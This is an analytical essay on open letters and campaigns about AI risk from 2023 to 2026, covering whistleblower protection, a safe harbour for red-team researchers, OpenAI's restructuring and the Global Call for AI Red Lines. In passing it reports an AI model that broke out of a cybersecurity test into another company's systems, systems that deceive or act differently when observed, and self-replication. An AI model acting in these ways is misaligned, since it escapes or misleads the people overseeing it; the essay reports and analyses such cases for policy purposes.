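| Demand | Pause letter and April brief | DAIR reply | FAccT statement | Letter to Congress | Letter to Sunak | Summit attendees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause in training the largest models | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
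| Labels for synthetic media | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Audits or independent testing | Yes | No | Mentioned as something the field can do | No | No | Yes |
| Liability or accountability of developers | Yes | Yes | No | "AI accountability" in general | No | Yes |
| Disclosure of training data | No | Yes | No | No | No | Transparency in general |
| A say for the people affected | In general terms only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

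The Future of Life Institute and the DAIR authors wanted nearly the same thing on provenance. The DAIR authors wrote that it should always be clear when people are encountering synthetic media. In its brief, the institute recommended standards that would let a reasonable person tell whether content is synthetic, and laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

They were also close on liability. In its brief, the institute asked whether a harmful decision is the fault of the developer, the deployer, the user "or the AI system itself", the kind of question that misplaced blame in the view of the DAIR statement. But it answered that the law should hold developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence. A developer that had authorised the harmful use would share liability with the company that deployed the system. This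 rule is stricter and more detailed than anything in the counter-statements.

The two groups agreed less fully on auditing. The institute wanted accredited outside auditors to certify powerful systems, and any system likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing, before release. The summit attendees would have agreed with much of this, but they also wanted regulators and researchers to set the terms on which evaluators get access to data. They wanted testers to examine systems in actual use as well as in the laboratory, and to ask whether AI was the right tool for the job.

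The American advocacy group Accountable Tech distrusted audits more. Its *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* recommended clear prohibitions over "complex frameworks that rely primarily on auditing", especially when companies audit themselves or hire the auditor. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, whose members included Alondra Nelson, was more favourable. Its *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023) treated evaluation as useful and asked the US government for common documentation standards and legal protection for people who audit AI in good faith.

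The institute's brief had a real gap on the disclosure of training data. It opened with a quotation from Catelijne Muller, a former adviser to the EU on AI, who complained that "We don't know what these [AI] systems are trained on", but none of its seven recommendations would have required companies to reveal this.

### Who decides

The DAIR statement agreed with the pause letter that decisions about AI should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". It added that they should not be left to academics enjoying an "AI summer" either, whom it described as largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley. It called for the conversation to include immigrants who face automated border controls, workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering model outputs, artists, and gig workers.

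The institute's plan for safety protocols gave no role to anyone outside the labs and the expert community. The April brief ends by calling for civil society and the public to work alongside industry, but doesn't explain how they would take part.

The two sides disagreed partly because they feared different things. If the danger is that a model might help someone make a weapon, it is natural to ask specialists whether it can. Specialists are less obviously the right people to decide whether an employer should use software to fire staff, because the staff know things about the job that specialists don't and have to live with the result. But the institute's demand would have affected everyone who uses AI, and its complaint about unelected leaders is hard to reconcile with a process left to labs and experts.

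### What counts as evidence

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cites a lot of material from the companies that the institute wanted to restrain. It cites interviews with Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis to show that "top AI labs" acknowledge profound risks. Its evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" is OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. When people warn about a product they sell, the warning can be good evidence because it seems to go against their interest, but not if it also works as advertising, as critics of the extinction statement complained. The summit attendees wrote that companies must not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework", and warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts would concentrate its power further.

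The two camps also relied on different kinds of evidence. The attendees cited "a decade's worth of evidence" of discrimination, security lapses and other harms, and the letter to Congress mentioned arrests that had already happened. No such record can exist for extinction, so the institute used a 2022 survey of over 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity. Such surveys report opinions, so they offer little to a reader who doubts that AI researchers can predict the distant future.

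A government could accept both kinds of evidence and act on both, but officials can also use uncertainty about one risk as a reason to delay rules on another. Four days before the letter to him came out, Sunak asked in a speech how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He offered a £100 million taskforce to test models instead. The summit attendees replied that the need for more research in some areas was no reason to put off rules for harms that were already well documented. This is a more precise version of the distraction claim, though it is uncertain how much the focus on extinction influenced Sunak's position. He also said that his government would "always have a presumption to encourage" innovation, so he might have avoided regulation anyway.

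### How the organisers replied

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, responded to complaints from researchers the letter had cited. He said a citation meant only that "they're endorsing that sentence", not the letter. This defence doesn't work for "Stochastic Parrots", because the sentence citing it relies on the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", which the DAIR authors singled out as hype. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a co-author of another of the twelve cited works, also rejected the premise, telling Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make existential threats worse.

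Tegmark also said that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute made the same point in its answers to critics and cited its support for American action against misleading claims about AI. It responded to the charge of hype by saying that no known law of nature prevented machines from matching people at almost any task, but conceded, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

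The institute then suggested that readers who still thought human-level AI was hype could support the pause, because systems were growing more powerful in any case and malicious people could misuse them. Its examples included a drug-discovery model that researchers had shown could generate new biochemical weapons, and a person who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. This was a better argument for an appeal to both camps than the one in the letter, since it did not depend on digital minds. But it did not explain why the pause should apply only to models more powerful than GPT-4.

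By October the Future of Life Institute had moved closer to its critics' position. In a joint letter to members of Congress, the institute and Encode Justice called choosing between documented harms and catastrophic threats a "false choice", and asked for licences for high-risk uses of narrow AI as well as for general-purpose models. The FAccT signatories had complained about harm from systems at every level of capability, and the licences would have covered some of the simpler systems.

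However, licensing had critics in the present-harm camp. Altman called for regulation at a Senate hearing in May. Afterwards, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who later signed the FAccT statement, told The Verge that a licence could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" (*The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*). She said companies would point to it and carry on as before, without "any real liability when these systems go wrong".

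## Letters with narrower demands, 2024–2025: whistleblowing, outside testing and company structure

Myers West feared that a company might treat its licence as a formality. Outsiders can object to this only if they know what the company is doing. Between March 2024 and April 2025, three groups published open letters about who can learn what AI companies are doing and who can intervene. One group asked AI companies to let employees speak about risks, and another asked them to let outside researchers test their models. The third asked two American attorneys general to keep OpenAI under the control of its nonprofit. A person could support all three requests without deciding whether discrimination or extinction is the greater danger.

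### Who signed "A Right to Warn"

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Former OpenAI employees Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, as did former DeepMind employee Ramana Kumar. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, previously at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign by name. The four current OpenAI employees and two other former ones signed anonymously.

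Employees were much more willing to sign by July 2026, when staff at several companies published a letter about being able to slow AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a count of 1,095 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The thirteen signers began with risks that "range from the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" through manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Their demand covered all of these risks, while the pause letter's demand applied only to the most powerful models. They wanted protection for "risk-related concerns" but did not define risk, so an employee who thought a product discriminated against some users could claim the same protection as one who feared losing control of a model.

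The letter's three endorsers were Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all of whom had signed the extinction statement. No AI ethics scholar endorsed the letter.

### The four commitments

The signers first asked companies not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with "any vested economic benefit", meaning shares or other pay they have already earned. Second, they asked companies to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Third, they asked companies to support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to the public too, as long as they protected trade secrets.

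The fourth commitment, which went furthest, was that companies would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signers accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go public until then. This gives companies a reason to set up such a process quickly, because without one they are not entitled to hear about a problem before the press does.

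### The agreements at OpenAI and the gap in the law

Kokotajlo's own case shows why the first commitment mentions vested benefits. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). A former employee bound by such an agreement could not criticise the company's safety practices, even using only facts that were already public. OpenAI backed down after press coverage in May, a few weeks before the letter came out, so the letter did not cause that change. Its signers, however, were asking for a general commitment from every advanced AI company.

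American law would have been little help to him. The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Private-sector employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous often can't point to a law the company is breaking, because none exists yet.

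Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen the danger and told a government agency, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them from being fired.

The same gap in protection exists for present harms that are legal. Ordinary law may already protect someone who reports illegal discrimination, but it may not protect someone who reports that a chatbot is leaving vulnerable users worse off.

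### Company policy and legislation since 2024

OpenAI backed down on equity, but the risk of retaliation remained. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues do not claim to know which account is true, but they argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case and that her former colleagues will draw their own conclusions about whether to speak up.

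In 2025 California passed SB 53, which includes AI-specific whistleblower protection. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law protects safety disclosures only if they concern a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The thirteen employees had asked for protection across the whole range of risks, from inequality to extinction. Under SB 53, an employee with a concern about child safety would have to rely on other laws.

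The main federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had cited the employees' letter in 2024 when he questioned OpenAI about its agreements, introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger is legal. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and companies could not force them into arbitration under a clause signed in advance. The bill also covers reports of violations of federal law in the development or use of AI.

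The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) cites a present harm, chatbots that encourage users' delusions, as an example of why the bill is needed. It lists independent contractors, whom the 2024 letter did not mention, among those the bill would protect. That could matter to the present-harm camp because AI companies often hire outside workers to label data and filter outputs, though the bill might not help workers employed by outsourcing firms abroad.

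The bill was still pending in Congress in November 2026. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block.

House members had included whistleblower protections in a separate proposal, the Great American AI Act. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes it as a 269-page draft that would also override state rules on AI development for three years. The members later split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models, including California's, so it could also affect SB 53's whistleblower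 rules.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress sits in January, and any bill not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Two and a half years after the letter, California's was the only AI-specific protection among these measures that had become law.

### The safe harbour letter of March 2024

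Outside researchers had a different obstacle. To find out whether an image generator will produce sexual pictures of real people, a researcher has to ask it for them, which the company's terms of service usually forbid. The same problem arises for someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will help make a weapon. In Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, the organisers of the letter explained that companies could respond by suspending the researcher's account or even by suing. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.)

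The organisers asked companies for two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing the flaws they find. The organisers mainly had in mind lawsuits under two American laws, one against hacking and one against breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would not close those researchers' accounts. The second promise is necessary because researchers who lose their accounts can't continue the work, even if they are safe from a lawsuit. Strict enforcement of the terms of service can also discourage careful researchers more than malicious users, who have little reason to respect those terms.

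Companies already offered some protection to people who looked for ordinary security holes, such as a way into someone else's account. The organisers wanted to extend this protection to research on any flaw in a model's behaviour, and mentioned misuse, bias and copyright. They built on work from both AI ethics and AI safety. Their post cites a proposal by the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, to protect outside auditors legally. The post's reading list includes *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on the public safety risks of the most advanced models.

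Researchers at MIT, Princeton and Stanford drafted the letter, according to Mearian in Computerworld. It had over 100 signatures in the first days and more than 300 when ETCentric published *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*. The present-harm camp was well represented. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) names Deborah Raji, who had also signed the FAccT statement, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a fairness researcher at Brown University. It also names the journalist Julia Angwin, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the organisers. Mearian adds Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology and the president of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. None of these people is known mainly for work on extinction or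 loss of control, although other signatories may be.

It is unclear whether Margaret Mitchell signed this letter. Mearian reports that executives from Hugging Face, where she works, signed it, but does not name them.

OpenAI saw an early draft of the proposal and, before the letter was public, extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was a concession, though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still ambiguous. Other companies did less, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief from February 2025, found that none of the seven leading developers it assessed offered comprehensive protection.

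### "Not for Private Gain" and the control of OpenAI

In April 2025 another group's letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), asked Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, to demand an explanation of OpenAI's planned restructuring and to stop it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Under the new plan, control would pass to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns.

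The signers' argument was mostly about who can enforce OpenAI's promises. Under the existing structure, the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to put its charitable mission first, and the attorneys general can take action if they don't. The signers argued that in a public benefit corporation, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and the public good, and shareholders would usually want more profit. The signers also objected to the possible loss of the cap on investors' returns, above which profits go to the nonprofit.

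A petition from more than 50 leaders of California nonprofits had asked Bonta to ensure that OpenAI's nonprofit received adequate compensation. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* points out that the new letter's signers rejected this approach. They held that no price would be enough, because a nonprofit set up to guide the development of powerful AI could not buy back the same influence with the money.

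The letter has 35 individual signers, ten of whom had worked at OpenAI (Fortune counted nine at launch). The ten include Kokotajlo and Hilton, who also signed the right-to-warn letter. Eleven more signers are academics in law, economics and business, including Lawrence Lessig of Harvard and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Others come from advocacy groups, including Encode (formerly Encode Justice), a Catholic social justice lobby and a children's legal institute. Two organisations also signed.

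The three signers listed as AI researchers are Hinton, Russell and Margaret Mitchell. Two years earlier, Russell had advised on the draft of the pause letter, and Mitchell had co-written the DAIR reply to it.

Mitchell signed even though the letter repeatedly discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and even quotes the extinction statement. These passages serve mainly to hold OpenAI to its own words. If its leaders believe AGI could be this powerful and dangerous, they should not weaken the duty to put the public first. A reader who considers AGI hype can follow that argument too. Two of the signers, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), made this explicit soon afterwards in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, writing that AGI is a contested concept and that experts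 disagree on whether anyone can achieve it, or should try.

### Do procedural demands attract both camps?

Mitchell's signature is the best evidence that they do, because we can compare her responses to two letters. She rejected a pause justified by fear of "powerful digital minds", but signed the 2025 letter's demand about corporate control alongside people who take that fear seriously. The DAIR reply had said that accountability lies with the builders of AI, and the 2025 letter asked for that accountability.

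However, it is only one signature, and the two letters differ in more than the type of demand. The 2025 letter targeted one company, OpenAI, which many people who disagree about extinction risk distrust. It also concerned money and power, which the present-harm camp had written about for years. Mitchell is the clearest example of an AI ethics scholar on the list, while Hinton, Russell and several of the former OpenAI employees had publicly expressed concern about catastrophic risk.

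The right-to-warn letter is weak evidence either way. Only company insiders could sign, which excluded most AI ethics scholars regardless of their views. The organisers could have sought endorsers anywhere, though, and all three they listed were among those who had already warned of extinction. The subject was familiar to the present-harm camp, since Timnit Gebru had lost her job at Google after a dispute over what she could publish, and the signers acknowledged that they were "not the first to encounter or speak about these issues". The list of names does not show whether the organisers did not ask AI ethics scholars or the scholars declined.

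The signers of the safe harbour letter whom reporters named leaned towards AI ethics instead. The letter's organisers included Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA) said in its statement of support that one of its members helped write the letter. For both letters, the named signers seem to come from the organisers' professional circles, which suggests that who signs depends at least as much on who invites them as on what the letter asks for.

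The FAccT statement of 2023 drew people from both AI ethics and AI safety without proposing a specific procedure, so a procedural demand isn't necessary to attract both, either. As with the three later letters, people could sign it without ranking one kind of harm above another.

"Not for Private Gain" was followed in August 2025 by a second letter from the same authors, who broadened their coalition by sharing the work of organising. OpenAI had said in May that its nonprofit would keep control, but the details were still unsettled, and the new letter asked the company for more transparency about its plans. Encode (2025) lists the co-organisers as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, philanthropies and labour organisations. More than 100 people and groups signed.

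## The text of the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN on 22 September 2025. Its three organisers were much more alike than the three behind the August 2025 letter on OpenAI, who came from quite different parts of civil society. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit in Paris, started the project. The Future Society, which advises governments on AI policy, joined in July 2025. The third organiser was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded.

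### How the organisers arrived at red lines

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's director, researched possible appeals and wrote the first drafts in February 2025. The acknowledgements on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website also credit two colleagues with a survey comparing policy measures, in which red lines got the most support. So the organisers had some evidence that a call for red lines would be popular, regardless of which lines it included.

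The organisers then tested drafts on other readers, and those they thank include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI (a group that campaigns against superintelligence) and Adam Khoja, who led work on the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Most of the others also work on catastrophic risk. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is the clearest exception. None of the named readers is known mainly for research on fairness, but the organisers say the full list of readers is very long.

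### Eight sentences

The call is about 185 words long. It first grants that AI could do a great deal for human wellbeing, then warns that AI's current course presents "unprecedented dangers". It says AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and escalate six kinds of risk: engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people including children, national and international security concerns, mass unemployment, and systematic human rights violations.

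This list covers far more than the extinction statement did. It is unclear how deliberate the order is, because the French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, puts manipulation before disinformation, though pandemics come first in both languages. Human rights come last in the English version, and most of what the present-harm camp studies has to fit under that item, since the call does not mention discrimination, surveillance or badly paid data work.

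The verb "escalate" helps make the sentence acceptable to both the AI ethics and AI safety camps, because AI can only escalate risks that already exist. However, the sentence is about AI that may soon far surpass people, which doesn't describe the software behind a wrongful arrest.

After listing six risks, the Call spends two sentences on a seventh, loss of control. It says that some advanced systems have already shown "deceptive and harmful behavior" and yet are getting more autonomy, and that many experts warn "meaningful human control" will become harder in the coming years. It offers no comparable argument about jobs or human rights. Its reference to the behaviour of AI systems is also the kind of language the DAIR statement had criticised for treating software as an agent.

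The rest of the call urges governments to act before "the window for meaningful intervention closes" and to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". Taken literally, "universally" excludes from the red lines any practice that some governments accept, such as surveillance of their own citizens. The call says the red lines should build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and make "all advanced AI providers" accountable to shared thresholds. That clause might not cover a police force that buys facial recognition software, because the force is a customer rather than a provider.

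The final sentence is the demand, for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". This is more specific than the extinction statement. (In September 2026 more than 20 political leaders issued a statement on controlling advanced AI, but it is not binding and sets no technical thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).)

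### Why "extinction" is missing

The organisers also posted the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about catastrophic AI risk, where one reader was disappointed that it didn't mention extinction. An organiser replied that the team had hesitated over the word and deliberately left it out because including it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing".

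The organiser called losing meaningful human control "the precursor to most worst-case scenarios, including extinction". Advisers and early signatories had also told the team that policymakers and the public found loss of control more concrete than extinction. People who fear extinction therefore give up little by signing, and a former president can sign without appearing to predict it.

This is unusually direct evidence that an organiser chose words to widen support. But the organiser mentions only heads of state and organisations, and nothing in the reply suggests that the team dropped the word to win over AI ethics scholars, though dropping it may have helped with them too.

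The organisers were less careful to avoid the subject in their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). It quotes Russell as saying that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history and that world powers must "ensure it is not the last". It also describes recent cases of AI-driven delusion and suicide as "only early glimpses of far greater dangers". This includes present harms in the argument, but as a sign of worse to come, and a researcher who thinks those deaths are reason enough for regulation could find that framing hard to accept.

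### Examples instead of a list

The call demands red lines without saying what they are. The organisers give examples in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) on their website, but write there that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Scientists and diplomats are to settle the definitions later. The FAQ is not part of what people signed, and the organisers warn that it may not reflect every signatory's views.

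The FAQ divides the examples into prohibited uses, which restrict what people and organisations may do with AI, and prohibited behaviours, which restrict what an AI system may do or be able to do. The World Economic Forum (2025) had published the same division in March. The table lists each example with any precedent the organisers cite for it.

| Group | To be prohibited | Precedent claimed | In the FAQ since |
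| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Handing nuclear launch authority or critical command-and-control decisions to AI | Agreement between the US and China | Launch |
| Use | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability | None | Launch |
| Use | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Adoption by all 193 UNESCO member states | Launch |
| Use | AI systems that deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human | None | Launch |
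| Use | Generating child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative interactions with minors | None | 2026 |
| Use | Manipulating large populations with AI that persuades better than human experts | None | 2026 |
| Behaviour | Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks | None | Launch; more detail in 2026 |
| Behaviour | Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | Launch |
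| Behaviour | Replicating or significantly improving itself without human authorisation | Consensus among senior Chinese and US scientists | Launch |
| Behaviour | Being impossible to terminate immediately after a loss of control | Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) | Launch |

The launch version makes the call an appeal to both AI ethics and AI safety. Mass surveillance is a long-standing subject of AI ethics research, and undisclosed impersonation is close to the concern about unlabelled synthetic media in the DAIR statement. The launch version lists both alongside bioweapons and self-replicating AI, without ranking them. A person who cares about only one of these can sign and hope that negotiators will include it.

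The two groups of examples partly follow the split between the camps. All four behaviours mainly worry the catastrophic-risk camp, while surveillance and impersonation, which are present-harm topics, are listed as uses. But the same harm can belong to either group, depending on who has to prevent it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, lists impersonation under both. A rule on use would forbid people to direct an AI to mimic somebody, while a rule on behaviour would require developers to build systems that never claim to be human, even when a user tells them to. The post treats surveillance in the same way. The call could therefore have listed present-harm topics under behaviours too, which would have made developers responsible for them, as the DAIR authors wanted.

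### Checking the precedents

The organisers present the nuclear example as "a principle already agreed upon by the US and China". Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached that agreement when they met in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". National security adviser Jake Sullivan called this the first such statement by the two countries, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point.

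The Lima agreement is a real precedent, but it is narrower than the FAQ's example. The FAQ would also keep AI out of "critical command-and-control decisions", which could include deciding whether a radar signal is an incoming missile. A president who orders a launch because an AI system wrongly reported an attack is still making the decision, as the Lima wording requires. The leaders also affirmed a need but did not create a prohibition that anyone could verify. Elsewhere in the 2026 FAQ, the organisers more accurately describe the agreement as covering decisions over the use of nuclear weapons.

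The claim about UNESCO has a similar problem. In the list of examples, the organisers write that all 193 member states have adopted a ban on social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and mass surveillance. Further down, they explain that the states adopted the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which calls for such a ban. UNESCO recommendations, unlike treaties, are not legally binding, so states that use AI for mass surveillance could adopt this one without having to stop.

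Scientists, not governments, agreed on the self-replication precedent at a meeting in Beijing in 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of that meeting, includes a useful proposal for enforcement. Developers would have to prove that their systems will not cross a line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

Weapons of mass destruction have the strongest precedent, because the two conventions are binding treaties. But a commenter in the LessWrong thread on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* objected that the Biological Weapons Convention had no verification measures, and that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme right after signing. An organiser replied that the team knew this history and had mentioned verification and enforcement in the call because of it, and offered to see about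 adding a caveat. The 2026 FAQ still has no caveat, but it adds the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

### Turning two examples into rules

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes a method for defining a red line. Regulators describe one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then work through examples to narrow the grey area between them. Developers then have to prove that their systems stay on the acceptable side of the line. Applying the method to impersonation and self-replication shows how different the two are.

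A regulator might write a rule on impersonation that requires anyone who runs a conversational AI system to tell each person at the start that it is an AI, and forbids the system from ever denying this to someone who sincerely asks. The rule would allow a clearly labelled chatbot on a bank's website but prohibit an AI phone agent from telling a customer that she is speaking to a human on the fraud team.

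Unclear cases include a user asking a chatbot to play a human character and a company disclosing the AI only deep in its terms and conditions. It is harder to classify an email that an AI drafted and a person checked before sending. The regulator could exclude it because a person is answerable for the message, but would then have to specify how much checking is enough.

Compliance with this rule is fairly easy to check. Inspectors can pose as customers, call the phone agent and ask whether it is human. They can also try to trick the system, because the rule offers little protection if a clever prompt can defeat it. Consumer protection agencies could investigate complaints about legitimate businesses and impose fines. Fraudsters are a bigger problem because they can run a downloaded model on their own computers and ignore the rule. A matching duty on developers would help, though a fraudster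 may be able to retrain the model to remove its refusals.

For self-replication, the rule might be that no developer may train or deploy an AI system that can copy itself to a computer its operator has not approved and keep running there. According to the post, self-replication is easier to define than "power-seeking" because copying involves identifiable actions. The rule would still have to define approval, and because cloud services routinely start extra copies of a model when demand rises, operators would need a way to approve a known set of machines in advance. One LessWrong commenter also worried about evolutionary algorithms, a common technique in which programs copy and vary candidate solutions. The rule would exempt most of these because it covers only copies that run on unapproved machines.

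It is harder to settle what "can" means. The organisers' example would prohibit systems "capable of" replication, whether or not they ever do it. In the LessWrong thread, someone linked a paper titled *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. The reply was that the paper shows replication is possible in principle, but that current systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. Whether a developer has already broken the rule therefore depends on the test. Replicating in a laboratory, where the system has its own files and an undefended computer, would be much easier than replicating on the open internet.

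A tester can show that a system crosses the line by watching it do so, but it is much harder to show that it never will. Experts at a London workshop on red lines in December 2025 pointed out that some advanced systems act differently when they detect that they are being observed (The Future Society, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, 2026). They suggested that companies renting out computing power should keep logs, which could help an inspector spot an unapproved copy of a system.

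Some red lines would also have to be enforced before they are crossed. A fine can make a company disclose its chatbots, but it cannot recall a system that is already copying itself between machines. The organisers therefore propose mandatory safety audits, national licensing and an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors would need access to AI companies before a system is released, and access to training runs to enforce the ban on development.

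According to the post, developers of today's large language models could probably not pass such an inspection. They would have to prove that their systems will not cross a given line, and "probably they cannot", because nobody understands the models well enough. If governments accepted that and still demanded proof, a ban on self-replication could stop the development of advanced language models. The 22-word statement of 2023 did not ask for anything so drastic, and some signers of the Global Call would probably not agree to it.

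The "significantly improving themselves" part of the same example is even harder. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models. If the rule covers only improvement without human approval, a company could comply by having an employee approve changes that nobody has time to read. Participants in the London workshop also said that AI-driven self-improvement had already begun, which would make any threshold contentious.

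A treaty covering both impersonation and self-replication would need two systems of enforcement. Existing consumer agencies could handle most of the work on impersonation and tolerate occasional failures. Preventing self-replication would require a new inspectorate with access to secret research, and even one failure might be unacceptable. Governments could easily set up one system without the other, so listing both examples in the call does not guarantee action on both.

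### Vagueness and voluntary commitments

The forum user habryka objected, "The central question is what are the lines!" Segerie answered that the call is intentionally broad because the exact wording of a red line is "pretty finicky" and has to come from a dedicated negotiation. He agreed that some red lines would be useless and some might do harm.

Segerie's answer reasonably describes how treaties work. A campaign group that published precise thresholds in September 2025 would have lost signers over each one, and diplomats would have rewritten them all. But without precise thresholds, the signatures cannot show support for any particular red line. Governments could meet the demand in full by agreeing on bioweapons and cyberattacks and leaving out surveillance. Signing is therefore riskier for the present-harm camp, because its topics appear only as examples or in the preamble, neither of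 which is binding.

The organisers argue against relying on voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The organisers wrote on LessWrong that nothing prevents a company from setting its thresholds too high, or not setting any, and that careful companies then lose out to careless ones. They think governments should turn the promises into common rules and enforce them. Participants at the London workshop more modestly suggested that regulators begin by checking whether companies keep their own promises.

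Starting from company policies also affects which red lines seem ready to adopt. The organisers write that companies have begun to put the red lines on AI behaviours into practice, and quote OpenAI's commitment to halt development of a model above a critical level of cyber capability until adequate safeguards are specified. They do not claim the same progress on red lines for uses such as social scoring. A treaty built on company frameworks would at least have outsiders check compliance, as civil society groups wanted in 2023, but it might be limited to the subjects the companies chose.

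In one recent exception, according to the 2026 FAQ, Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter asking their own companies to keep the same limits.

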